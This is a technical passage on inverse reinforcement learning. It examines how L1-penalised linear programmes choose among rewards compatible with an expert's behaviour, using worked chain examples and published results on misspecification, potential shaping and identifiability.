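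The function p(x) equals x when x is positive and 2x when x is negative, so losing to a rival counts double. Suppose the expert beats one rival by 10 and loses to another by 4 under one reward, and beats both by 2 under a second reward. A plain sum would favour the first reward by 6 to 4, but the doubled penalty reduces its score to 10 − 8 = 2, so the second reward scores higher. Ng and Russell chose the factor of 2 heuristically. Since p(x) is the smaller of x and 2x, it fits into a linear programme in the same way as the minimum over actions.

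The penalty discourages rewards under which a rival policy has a higher estimated value than the expert's but doesn't forbid them, whereas the tabular programme forbids any violation of the Bellman inequalities. A strict constraint would be risky here because the estimated values contain errors and the chosen features may not allow any useful reward under which the expert is optimal. Brown University's slides give the second reason for a similar soft penalty in Ng and Russell's algorithm for continuous states.

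On the three-state chain, let each state be its own feature and let every trajectory start in state 1. The expert's discounted visits to the three states are 1, 0.9 and 8.1. If the first rival always goes left, its visits are 10, 0 and 0. The programme maximises −9α₁ + 0.9α₂ + 8.1α₃, which gives the reward (−1, 1, 1). The expert's policy and the best policy for this reward both have a value of 8 from state 1, so the algorithm stops.

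The reward it returns is compatible but makes states 2 and 3 equally good, so an agent could do equally well by moving back and forth between them forever. The objective has no L1 term to favour a reward of zero in state 2. Adding one with a weight between 0.9 and 8.1 would give the reward (−1, 0, 1), under which always going right is the only optimal policy.

The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities and must solve a complete planning problem in every round. The Brown slides describe it as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

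### Why one version returns only −1, 0 or 1

O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a version of this algorithm can return only three values for each feature's weight: −1, 0 or 1. For each feature i, O'Briant keeps a running total m(i), which is the expert's discounted visits minus the rival's, summed over all rounds so far. The next reward maximises

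Σ m(i)α(i) − 1.2 Σ |α(i)|, with every weight between −1 and 1.

A weight is therefore 1 if m(i) is above 1.2, −1 if m(i) is below −1.2, and 0 in between. The value 1.2 corresponds to λ in the threshold rule for the penalised programme.

O'Briant attributes this algorithm to Ng and Russell, but it adds the L1 term and drops their doubled penalty. Without the doubling, the gaps between the expert and all rivals add up to one fixed coefficient per feature, which pushes each weight to a limit or to zero. The doubling changes the slope of the objective wherever a rival's value equals the expert's, and the solution can lie at one of those points.

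For example, suppose there are two features and two rivals. The expert's value exceeds one rival's by 3α₁ + α₂ and the other's by −2α₁ + α₂. Ng and Russell's objective gives the weights (0.5, 1), at which the expert ties with the second rival. O'Briant's version adds the two gaps to get α₁ + 2α₂, and the cut-off of 1.2 then gives (0, 1). The restriction to three values therefore comes from O'Briant's version, not the original.

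The cut-off also becomes easier to exceed as the rounds go on, because it applies to a running total. Over the 200 or so rounds of O'Briant's tests, differences averaging just over 0.006 visits per round would add up to more than 1.2 if they all had the same sign.

O'Briant tested the algorithm on 5 × 5 grids, with a discount factor of 0.95 and trajectories of ten steps. The squares were divided into three, four or five groups, and all squares in a group had the same reward, so the algorithm estimated one reward per group. In half the tests, "wind" blew the expert in a random direction 30 per cent of the time, as in Ng and Russell's grid. In the other half, the expert had "preference shocks". At each step, a new random number was added to the value of each action, and the expert took the action with the highest total. The table gives averages over 20 trials with 1,000 recorded steps each.

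| Squares | True reward | Estimate, preference shocks | Estimate, wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three groups** | | | |
| Centre | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Left and right of centre | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| All others | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Four groups** | | | |
| Centre | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Left and right of centre | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| All others except corners | 0.94 | 0.90 | −0.80 |
| Corners | −1 | −1 | −0.60 |

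An average of 0.95 means that 19 trials returned 1 and one returned 0. With preference shocks, the algorithm did well on the three-group grid, where the true rewards happen to be close to 1 and −1. On the five-group grid, it mostly returned (1, 0, 0, 0, −1) for true rewards of (1, 0.36, 0.36, 0.33, −1), which O'Briant likens to rounding to the nearest integer.

With four groups and only 100 recorded steps, though, the algorithm tended to return (0, 0, 1, −1). Rounding doesn't describe this result, because the best square on the grid gets no reward. The third group contains 18 of the 25 squares, so differences in visits to it are probably larger and pass the cut-off more easily.

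Wind made the results much worse. In the four-group grid, the estimate for most of the squares has the wrong sign. O'Briant explains that one cannot learn from random gusts which action the expert would have ranked second, or by how much. This is the familiar ambiguity of IRL, since an expert in a windy world can still be optimal. As long as the centre is the best square, the expert heads there and stays, whether the other squares have a reward of 0.94 or −0.94. O'Briant recommends the algorithm only when one can assume that rewards are −1, 0 or 1.

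### Records that contradict themselves

The tabular programme needs one action for each state, but a record may contain several. Suppose food appears alternately at the two ends of the chain. The expert goes from state 1 to state 3, back to state 1, then to state 3 again, pausing for one step whenever it finds food. It pauses by choosing "right" in state 3 and "left" in state 1. The record then shows "right" twice and "left" once in each of the three states.

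An observer could treat the more frequent action in each state as the expert's policy. That gives the policy of always going right, for which the penalised programme returns (0, 0, 1) when λ is between 2 and 3.8, with no reward for the food in state 1.

Alternatively, the observer could require every recorded action to be optimal. Left and right must then be equally good in all three states, which forces the three values to be equal. Only constant rewards remain, and for any λ above zero the programme returns a reward of zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues expect this outcome whenever an expert pursues several conflicting goals in turn, as animals do in many behavioural experiments. The programme always has a solution, because the zero reward satisfies every Bellman inequality, although Zhu and colleagues say it may have none.

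One way to tolerate contradictions is to penalize violations instead of forbidding them, as Kamoutsi and colleagues do, as long as another condition excludes constant rewards.

### One reward for each subgoal

Zhu and colleagues instead split the record at the times when the goal changes. They solve the penalised programme separately for each segment and impose the inequalities only on the states the expert visited in that segment. They remove the other states from the transition matrices. If an action sometimes leads to a removed state, they scale up the remaining probabilities to add to 1. If it always does, they treat the action as leaving the agent where it is.

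This works on the chain. The expert's record splits into three trips, and within each trip the expert takes the same action in every state. With λ between 2 and 3.8, the programme returns the rewards (0, 0, 1) for the first trip, (1, 0, 0) for the second and (0, 0, 1) for the third.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a 48 × 48 grid where an expert, the "greedy snake", chases a single reward that jumps to a random square each time the snake collects it. The record contained 2,022 actions and 48 changes of location. In every segment of the record, the square with the largest inferred reward was the true location, and the optimal actions under the inferred rewards matched 94 per cent of the snake's actions. Solving all the segments took 0.43 seconds in total, because each involves only the few dozen states on the snake's path.

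The test was easy, however, because Zhu and colleagues gave the method the times at which the reward moved, and the reward moved when the snake reached it. Anyone with those times could find each reward from the snake's position at the end of the segment. The test shows that the smaller programme runs fast and gives sensible answers, but not that it can find goals that are hard to see.

With real data, the observer would have to find the splits too. Zhu and colleagues suggest detecting abrupt changes in a time series or fitting a model with hidden goals. Either approach must limit the number of segments, because if each step could be its own segment, any behaviour would count as optimal for a rapidly changing series of goals.

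In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) had already relaxed the optimality assumption in another way. Their method approximates the reward near each demonstration, so it only requires the demonstrated path to be locally optimal. A path can meet this condition even if a completely different route would have been better.

Contradictions can also arise when a record combines several experts. If the reward on the chain is (0.5, 0, 1), an expert with γ = 0.9 always goes right, but one with γ = 0.4 that starts in state 1 stays there because it discounts the later reward in state 3 more heavily. Their actions in state 1 conflict, although they have the same reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) extends the linear programme to such groups, inferring the shared reward and each expert's discount factor.

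### A shorter horizon than the expert's

Deliberately using the wrong discount factor γ can help an observer copy a single expert when records are short. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) tested this in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a linear programme based on Ng and Russell's and with another IRL method. The tests used ten environments of each of four kinds of grid task, all with a true γ of 0.99. Two kinds had a few rewarded goal squares, and the other two had denser rewards that depended on coloured objects.

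To choose γ by cross-validation, they set aside 20 per cent of the recorded state-action pairs, inferred a reward from the rest for each of 20 random values of γ between 0 and 0.99, and kept the value whose policy best matched the pairs they had set aside. The resulting policies disagreed with the expert in fewer states than policies learned with the true γ, and were almost as good as those from a γ chosen with full knowledge of the expert's policy. The chosen γ had to be lower than the true one because all 20 candidates were below 0.99, so the meaningful finding is that it gave better results.

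Xu and colleagues explain this as overfitting. They bound the loss from using a discount factor γ̂ when the true one is γ₀ by

2Rmax/(1 − γ̂)² · √(log(|S||Π|/2δ) / 2N) + Rmax(γ₀ − γ̂) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)),

where N is the number of recorded pairs, |S| is the number of states, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂. Raising γ̂ towards γ₀ shrinks the last term, which measures the cost of planning with too short a horizon. But it also makes more policies possible, and with little data it is easy to pick one that fits the record and is wrong elsewhere. A γ̂ somewhere in the middle can therefore give the smallest total.

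The idea in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is reasonable, but the argument has two gaps, one of which is in the proof. In the published bound, the error from limited data falls as the amount of data, N, grows. The derivation in the preprint's appendix has N in the numerator, so the error bound rises with more data. The preprint's version follows from the assumptions in the proof, and the published version does not.

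The other gap is that Xu and colleagues prove the number of policies grows with γ for a class of rewards that depend on the action, while their linear programme uses rewards that depend only on the state. With state-only rewards, γ doesn't affect which policies can be strictly optimal, so the number of policies alone can't explain the linear programme's results.

The treatment of missing states may be a simpler explanation. Where the record shows no action, the programme sets the expert's transition probabilities to zero, as if the process ended there. If the record from the chain covers states 1 and 2 but not state 3, the programme counts only one visit to state 3, although the expert would stay there forever. It therefore underestimates the discounted visits to state 3 by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). This factor is 2 for γ = 0.5, 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, so a smaller γ reduces the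 error.

An L1 penalty would make the result in this example even worse. With γ = 0.9, the summed margins for the two recorded states are −2R₁ − 0.8R₂ + 0.28R₃, so any λ above 0.28 removes the reward from state 3. For λ between 0.8 and 2, the programme returns (−1, 0, 0), which implies that the expert only wanted to leave state 1. The penalty discourages rewards in states missing from the record, even when the expert was heading for one of them.

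Xu and colleagues removed the L1 term because favouring a certain form of reward could distort their comparison of horizons. They give this reason in the preprint's appendix, although the preprint's pseudocode still contains an L1 weight, possibly left over from an earlier version. They also required every margin to exceed a positive number, much as in the hard-margin programme. Their results thus support a shorter horizon for copying an expert from limited data, but are not evidence for or against sparse rewards.

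### A wrong model of the expert

Xu and colleagues count mismatched actions but don't compare the inferred rewards with the true ones. A discount factor that helps reproduce the expert's actions can still badly distort the inferred reward.

In a chain of 51 states, the reward is 1 at the right end, 0.1 at the left end and zero in between. An expert with discount factor γ = 0.95 goes left from the first three states and right from all the others. An observer who knows this policy, the reward at the right end and the zeros in between can use the correct γ to infer that the reward at the left end is between 0.094 and 0.105. If the observer assumes γ = 0.99 instead, the inferred range is 0.63 to 0.64, about six times the true value. The expert goes left because it discounts the distant reward heavily, but the observer attributes this choice to a larger reward at the left end.

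Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study this kind of error in general. They derive exact conditions under which behaviour can differ from the assumed model without the error in the inferred reward exceeding a given limit. They conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". This is especially worrying because, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models are wrong in most applications.

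O'Briant tested the linear programme alongside the Nested Fixed Point algorithm, an econometric method that looks for the reward that makes the recorded choices most likely. The algorithm assumes that preference shocks cause all deviations from the best action. On the three-group grid with preference shocks, its average estimates were 0.99, 0.94 and −1, very close to the true rewards of 1, 0.95 and −1. When wind caused the deviations, its estimates were 1, −0.87 and −0.81.

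The squares to the left and right of the centre went from nearly the best to the worst on the grid. Wind pushes the expert sideways from the centre as often as up or down. The algorithm treats every push as a choice, so it infers that the expert likes these directions about equally. The other algorithms also did badly with wind, even though they modelled it correctly, so part of the problem is ambiguity, but the wrong model led this algorithm to a definite and mistaken answer.

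### Separating goals from biases

The obvious remedy is to infer how the expert chooses at the same time as what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't settle both. They describe an agent as a reward combined with a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Many combinations produce the same policy. On the chain, all of these agents always go right:

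| Planner | Reward in states 1, 2, 3 | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best policy | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Picks the worst policy | 0, 0, −1 | 1 |
| Goes right regardless of the reward | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The agent in the second row hates state 3 and always acts against its own interests. A published peer review of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* singles out this case, in which a planner is paired with the exact opposite of the true reward.

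Observing the agent in other environments would rule out some ordinary alternatives. If the two actions swapped effects, for example, the agent in the third row would end up in state 1. But the agents in the first two rows behave identically in every environment, apart from how they break ties. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that an observer cannot reduce this ambiguity by varying the environment, unlike the usual ambiguity in IRL.

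Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a reasonable preference for simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem either, because it can't separate the true combination from others that would lead to very bad results if someone acted on them. The table suggests why, since reversing two signs turns the first agent into the second and hardly lengthens the description. A real person's mixture of goals, habits and mistakes probably takes far longer to describe than either agent.

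The L1 norm does not help here, because it is the same for the first two agents and smallest for the third, whose reward is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell avoid the problem only by assuming that the expert is optimal, which leaves the first row as the only candidate.

One reply to this argument is that the choice between these explanations doesn't matter if they make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, accepts this for ordinary theories, because if no data can distinguish two of them, either will do for making predictions. Identical predictions are also enough for imitation, the purpose of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, but not for an assistant meant to help the expert on the chain. The assistant should carry the expert to state 3 under the first explanation and keep the expert away from it under the second.

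People surely don't systematically choose what they hate, and that assumption rules out perverse planners. It is the kind of simple "normative" assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say observers need and can't get from observation alone. But it leaves the realistic cases unresolved. Suppose an expert stays in state 1 of the chain if it starts there, but goes right from state 2. It could be patient, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of (0.95, 0, 1), or impatient, with γ = 0.4 and a reward of (0.5, 0, 1). Both are ordinary, and whether the impatience is a bias to correct or a preference to respect is itself a normative question.

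A more practical response is to improve the model of the expert. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways to do this. Researchers can add known human biases by hand or try to learn the model from data. Adding biases by hand works only for those already identified. Learning the model requires outside information about what the expert wants, such as tasks in which the observer already knows the reward. For example, if the observer knows that food in state 3 is the only reward in one experiment, the expert's behaviour there can reveal how patient it is. The observer can then use that estimate in experiments where the reward is unknown, provided the expert is equally patient in them.

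## When the sparse reward is not the intended one

The method requires an optimal expert, its complete policy and the exact transition probabilities. Even with all of these, the penalised programme returns a reward that is compatible with the policy but may not be the intended one. Whether a preference for sparse rewards helps recover the intended reward depends on which other rewards are compatible.

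### Goals instead of mimicry

The preference for sparse rewards helps most against rewards that only restate the policy and contain no information about goals, such as the one that gives 1 for the expert's actions and 0 for all others. *Offline Inverse RL* has a variant with 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for the rest, which shows that anyone who has seen the expert's actions can write down at least one compatible reward.

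On the three-state chain, paying 1 for each "right" gives a gap in action-value of exactly 1 in each state. The gaps add up to 3 and so does the L1 norm, a ratio of 1. Now suppose the only reward is 1 for choosing right in state 3:

| State | Value of right | Value of left | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.29 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 |

These gaps add up to 4.42 and the norm is 1. For a general discount factor γ, the gaps are γ², γ + γ² and 1 + γ, so the ratio of their sum to the norm is 1 + 2γ + 2γ². One reward makes all three actions optimal, because going right in states 1 and 2 brings the agent closer to state 3. The mimicry reward needs a separate reward for each action.

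The linear programme maximises the sum of the action-value gaps minus λ times the norm of the rewards, with all six rewards free to vary between −1 and 1. For any λ between 1 and 4.42, the only nonzero reward it returns is for going right in state 3. When λ is below 1, it also assigns −1 to going left in each of the three states, so the rewards again partly mimic the policy.

The threshold of 1 comes from the coefficient of the expert's action, which in state s is 1 + γc(s) when there are two actions. Here c(s) is that state's coefficient in the summed margins for rewards on states (−2, −1.8 and 3.8 on the chain). The 1 is the immediate reward for the action, the only part mimicry uses, and γc(s) is the action's effect on later visits. As γ approaches 0, γc(s) vanishes and goals lose their advantage. With γ = 0.1, the ratio for the single reward is only 1.22.

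For the expert who moves back and forth between states 1 and 2, every c(s) is zero, so all six coefficients are 1 or −1. The programme returns pure mimicry for λ below 1 and nothing for λ above 1. This seems right, because no useful reward on states can explain this expert's policy.

Ng and Russell's programme rules out rewards for actions more simply, because its rewards depend only on the state. The penalty then only selects among goals, which it does much less reliably.

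### A cost the expert could not avoid

Suppose the intended reward on the chain is (0, −5, 1), so the expert crosses state 2 despite its negative reward. For λ between 2 and 3.8, the linear programme returns (0, 0, 1), and at no λ does it give state 2 a lower reward than state 1.

On the original chain, the mistake does no harm if the learner (the agent that plans with the inferred reward) plans perfectly. We now add a detour from state 1 to state 3 through two new states, and the learner correctly assumes that both have a reward of 0.

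| Next state after state 1 | Value under (0, 0, 1) | Value under the intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| State 2 | 9 | 4 |
| First state of the detour | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The learner takes the shorter route through state 2, which is worth 4 under the expert's reward, although the longer route is worth 8.1. Any reward in state 2 from −9 to 1 would have produced the expert's original behaviour, but the shorter route is optimal only when that reward is at least −0.9, so the learner is wrong over about four fifths of the range. When the reward is −9, the shorter route is worth 0.

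Costs like this are common when the experts are people. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh split a person's reward into a part specific to the task and a part they bring to every task, such as staying healthy and solvent and not breaking moral or legal principles. Their example is a car that parks successfully but boxes in its neighbours. If the demonstrations would have looked the same without such a concern, looking for a sparse reward gives no reason to include it.

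The wrong reward can also do damage in the original environment if the learner plans badly. Suppose two poor policies start in state 1. The first always goes left, so it stays in state 1. The second goes right in states 1 and 2 but left in state 3, so it ends up alternating between states 2 and 3. The second policy's value is about 4.3 under (0, 0, 1) but about −19.4 under the intended reward, while the first policy's value is 0 under both, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders. In the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse proves that, apart from special cases, an optimal policy does not determine how the intended reward ranks the other policies. Those rankings matter because training often stops short of the optimum.

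### Liking one state or disliking another

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) illustrates the ambiguity of IRL with an agent that moves from A to B. The agent may like B, or it may dislike A. The choice between these explanations is harmless only if there is no third place, because the two rewards, (0, 1) and (−1, 0), then differ by a constant.

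Take a new environment with three states. From state 1 the agent can go to state 2 or straight to state 3. State 2 leads to state 3, and state 3 is absorbing. The expert chooses state 2. Since V(2) = R₂ + γV(3) and V(3) = R₃/(1 − γ), the condition V(2) ≥ V(3) reduces to

R₂ ≥ R₃.

The expert may be heading for state 2 because it is good, with the reward (0, 1, 0), or delaying its arrival in state 3 because it is bad, with the reward (0, 0, −1). Sparsity can't distinguish these rewards, because both are nonzero in one state and have a norm of 1 and summed margins of 1.

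The penalised programme doesn't pick either. Its objective is R₂ − R₃ − λ(|R₁| + |R₂| + |R₃|), so for any λ between 0 and 1 it returns (0, 1, −1), which combines both explanations and is less sparse than either. (The L1 norm also missed the sparsest reward in the hard-margin programme on the chain, for a different reason.)

The explanations come apart when state 1 gets a third exit, to a neutral absorbing state 4 with a reward of 0:

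| Reward in states 1, 2, 3 | Value of state 2 | Value of state 3 | Value of state 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | State 2 |
| 0, 0, −1 | −9 | −10 | 0 | State 4 |
| 0, 1, −1 | −8 | −10 | 0 | State 4 |

If the expert liked state 2, a learner given the linear programme's reward goes to the wrong place. Requiring non-negative rewards, as Zhu and colleagues' bisection code does, changes the inferred reward to (0, 1, 0), which is wrong if the expert was avoiding state 3. The restriction helps only if the observer already knows that no true reward is negative.

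### Where zero lies

In the original chain, suppose the expert receives −1 for each step before state 3, so the intended reward is (−1, −1, 0). This is (0, 0, 1) with 1 subtracted from every entry, so both rewards give the same margins, but the intended reward has an L1 norm of 2 and (0, 0, 1) has a norm of 1. The programme therefore returns (0, 0, 1) for λ between 2 and 3.8.

The shift is harmless as long as the agent can never stop. But let the agent quit, which ends the episode once it has collected the reward of its current state. From state 1:

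| Plan | Total under (0, 0, 1) | Total under (−1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Quit at once | 0 | −1 |
| Go to state 3 and stay | 8.1 | −1.9 |

The expert would quit, and the learner walks to state 3.

Adding a constant c to every reward adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the discounted return of an episode with T steps. If the agent can influence T, a positive c encourages longer episodes and a negative c shorter ones. Among rewards that differ only by a constant, the L1 norm is smallest when the median reward is zero. The penalty therefore tends to give a typical state a reward of zero, the same as the agent receives after the episode ends, although the expert's behaviour on the chain does not support this assumption.

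Amin and colleagues prove that two rewards on states lead to the same optimal policies in all the tasks they consider if and only if the rewards differ by a constant. These tasks never end, so they can fix the reward of one reference state at zero without loss of generality. If episodes could end, fixing that reward would be a substantive assumption about the expert.

Their result also does not allow the reward to be rescaled, because a task may add a known reward of its own to the person's. Suppose a designer takes the programme's answer for the chain and adds a bonus of 2 in state 1. The agent's behaviour now depends on the observer's choice of Rmax, which hardly mattered for inferring the reward. If the observer chose Rmax = 1, the sum is (2, 0, 1) and the agent settles in state 1. With Rmax = 10, the sum is (2, 0, 10) and the agent settles in state 3.

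### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

Constant shifts belong to a larger family of changes called potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Then add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. Along any endless path the additions cancel in pairs. The first move contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. Every policy that starts in the same state gains or loses the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same.

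Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential shaping or positive rescaling can make a different policy optimal in some environment.

If an episode ends after T steps, the cancellation leaves an extra γᵀΦ(s_T), so the potential must be zero in terminal states. A constant shift breaks this condition because it comes from a potential that is the same in every state, including terminal ones. That is why the agent that could quit behaved differently.

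Potential shaping can turn a reward for reaching a goal into one that looks like a reward for copying the expert. Start with the reward (0, 0, 1) on the chain and use the expert's values, 8.1, 9 and 10, as the potential. Every move to the right (including staying in state 3) then has a reward of 0, and the three moves to the left have rewards of −0.81, −1.71 and −0.9. If these are rewards for moving between states, they lead to the same optimal behavior as the original, so an agent still heads for state 3 if the two actions swap effects. But on a chain where moves never fail, an observer could record the same numbers as rewards for the actions "left" and "right". After the swap, an agent with those rewards would keep choosing "right" and get stuck in state 1.

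Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which changes to the reward cannot be detected from various kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts. They let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, and discuss in an appendix what happens if it depends on fewer of these. The table gives some of their results, and its last column applies them to the chain.

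| What the observer learns | What stays open for rewards on transitions | What stays open for rewards on states, on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The action-values of a known policy | Trades between possible next states that keep the average reward | Nothing |
| The policy of an expert that errs in a known, random way | The same trades, and potential shaping | A constant |
| Every optimal action in each state | Any change that keeps exactly these actions optimal | Any such change |
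| One optimal policy | Any change that keeps this policy optimal | The whole compatible set, including zero |

When rewards depend only on the state, most potential shaping is ruled out, and how much remains depends on which states can be reached from which. On the chain, the added term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) must be the same for both actions in each state. The actions lead from state 1 to states 1 and 2, and from state 2 to states 1 and 3, so all three potentials must be equal. In the example where the expert chooses state 2 over state 3, the agent never returns to state 1, so the potential and the reward there can take any value.

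### Taking the reward to a new environment

Trades between next states are the most dangerous item in the table. Suppose going right from state 1 succeeds half the time in training. A reward of 10 for success and −10 for failure then averages zero, so we cannot distinguish it from no reward by observing any behaviour in that environment. In a new environment where the move always succeeds, the same reward function gives 10 every time.

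Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, wherever the transition probabilities for a state and an action have changed, a reward that fits the training data perfectly can have any average value there under the new probabilities. The proof requires solving only two equations, one for the average under the old probabilities and one for the new. In the thesis, Skalse adds that, by one measure of distance between rewards, the error can come arbitrarily close to the maximum no matter how little the probabilities change.

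Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. If the reward on the chain is zero and we apply potential shaping with a potential of 1 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere, entering state 3 gives a reward of 0.9 and each further step there gives −0.1. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward for entering and staying is 0, as it should be. The total is 0.8 with γ = 0.5 and −9 with γ = 0.99, so an agent that should be indifferent would rush to state 3 in the first case and avoid it in the second.

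Rewards on states avoid both problems on the chain, because they have no next-state entries to trade and allow only constant shifts. For carrying a reward to a new environment, this restriction in Ng and Russell's programme matters more than the L1 penalty. But Skalse and colleagues note that using it means assuming the intended reward has this form, which may not be warranted. For instance, if an expert pays for fuel whenever it moves, its reward does not have this form unless the states record its last action.

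For rewards on states, the remaining problem is that the policy can leave penalties undetected and does not distinguish liking some states from disliking others. A better rule for choosing one compatible reward cannot fix this. Skalse proves in the thesis that if the compatible rewards differ in a way that matters for some purpose, every rule for choosing among them fails for some intended reward. For example, (0, 0, 1) and (0, −5, 1) produce the same policy on the chain, so a rule that uses only this policy must return the same reward for both experts. Once the detour opens, the experts prefer different routes, so the learner is wrong about at least one of them. Replacing the L1 norm with another criterion can change which expert the learner gets wrong.

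Inferring an unintended reward need not matter if the environment never changes. Amin and colleagues point out that someone who faces the same task repeatedly can copy the first demonstration. They also show that demonstrations in well-chosen additional tasks can identify the reward.

### Why compressed sensing gives better guarantees

The L1 norm is known for finding sparse solutions largely because of compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct a signal from few measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the signal's entries. In the mid-2000s, Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao showed that, for suitable measurements, the signal with the smallest L1 norm among those that match the measurements is exactly the sparse signal that produced them. Measurements are suitable, roughly, if no sparse signal makes them all tiny relative to the signal itself. Random weights meet this condition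 with high probability once there are somewhat more measurements than nonzero entries in the signal.

In IRL, each list of coefficients Fₛₐ is a set of weights, and the corresponding margin would be the measurement. If the observer somehow knew the sizes of the margins on the chain, choosing the smallest L1 norm would work well:

| Intended reward | Margins in states 1, 2, 3 | All rewards with these margins | Smallest L1 norm |
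|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.9, 1.9, 1 | c, c, 1 + c | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, −5, 1 | 0.4, 6.4, 6 | c, −5 + c, 1 + c | 0, −5, 1 |
| −1, −1, 0 | 0.9, 1.9, 1 | c, c, 1 + c | 0, 0, 1 |

The method recovers the hidden cost in state 2 exactly. It gets only the step cost wrong, because adding a constant to the true reward gives a smaller L1 norm. More generally, if the margins determine the reward up to a constant and more than half the states have a reward of zero, the method recovers the reward exactly.

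The expert's policy shows only that none of the margins is negative, which is also true for the zero reward. It doesn't show how large the margins are, and the L1 norm can't supply that information.

A closer comparison is one-bit compressed sensing, where the observer learns only whether each measurement is positive or negative. Yaniv Plan and Roman Vershynin showed that a linear programme can still approximately recover the direction of a sparse signal, though not its scale, which the signs don't determine. Their programme minimises the L1 norm while matching all the signs and fixing the sum of the absolute measurements to exclude the zero signal. When each state has two actions, the penalised programme solves the same problem just below its threshold λ₀, where it finds the compatible reward with the highest ratio of summed margins to L1 norm.

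Plan and Vershynin's guarantee does not carry over to IRL, even though the two methods can have the same objective and constraints. The guarantee requires enough random measurements, but in IRL the dynamics and the expert's policy fix the coefficients. Each pair of a state and an alternative action gives one list of coefficients, and watching the expert for longer adds no more. The chain supplies three signs, one of which follows from the other two. All three are positive for both (0, 0, 1) and (0, −5, 1), whereas random measurements would eventually include one that is positive for the first and negative for the second.

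### When to assume a sparse reward

Assuming sparsity can still be reasonable, because an observer often knows something about the expert besides its policy. As Skalse's thesis describes, if the intended reward is probably sparse and the method returns sparse rewards, one can ignore dense ones. The policy then only needs to distinguish the sparse rewards from one another.

On the chain, a strong enough sparsity assumption determines the reward's location and sign. If exactly one state has a nonzero reward and going right is strictly better than going left everywhere, the reward must be positive and in state 3, and only its size is unknown. If ties are possible, a negative reward in state 1 also fits. If two states may have nonzero rewards, the reward in state 2 can again range from −9 to 1. In the example where the expert chooses state 2 over state 3, both explanations remain possible even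 if we assume a single nonzero reward.

Shehab and colleagues study a case with both simple structure and informative data. Their expert randomises between actions in a known way, so its action probabilities give equations for the reward instead of inequalities. The reward changes over time, and one of their methods searches for the explanation with the fewest changes. In tests on a 5 × 5 grid, the reward changed five times in 50 steps. Given the exact policy, or an estimate from eight million trajectories, the method found all five changes. With 200,000 trajectories it found only about one on average, because an inaccurate policy estimate allows explanations with too few changes.

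Those rewards changed rarely, but they weren't sparse in Ng and Russell's sense, because between changes they had random values across the whole grid. A second method assumes instead that the reward at every moment is a mixture of a few fixed patterns. Shehab and colleagues tested it on an expert whose interest shifted between a home square and a water square. They then moved the inferred reward to grids with new walls or with squares that were hard to leave, and measured how likely the truly optimal behaviour was under the resulting policy. By this measure, the inferred reward closed about 94 per cent of the gap between the old policy and the best possible one in the grid with new walls, and about 73 per cent in the grid with hard-to-leave squares. These are good results, but the researchers had built the experts to have the structure that the method assumes.

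The penalised programme rests on the assumption that most states are equally good and a few are special. This is plausible for a maze with one exit, or an animal looking for food in a bare enclosure. Whether it holds also depends on how the observer divides the world into states. A goal that fills one square on a coarse grid may fill a hundred on a finer one, and the L1 norm of the reward grows a hundredfold if each square keeps the same reward. A goal that covers a quarter of the room is not sparse on any grid, even if it is a natural goal.

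The assumption that rewards are sparse is much less plausible for the highway driving that Abbeel and Ng used to motivate IRL. Speed, following distance and choice of lane matter at every moment, so nearly every state has a nonzero reward. A reward that was zero along most of the road might correctly identify the driver's destination but leave out most of what makes the driving good.

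## Other ways to choose among compatible rewards

The highway driver's reward is probably not sparse, so inferring a reward like it requires a different assumption, a more modest aim or better data. The table compares the main alternatives with the penalised programme.

| Method | What it assumes | What it returns | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised programme | An optimal expert with a known policy | One reward, mostly zeros | The expert's policy is optimal for it |
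| Bayesian IRL | A known pattern of mistakes and a prior belief about rewards | A probability for every reward | The right degree of uncertainty, if both assumptions hold |
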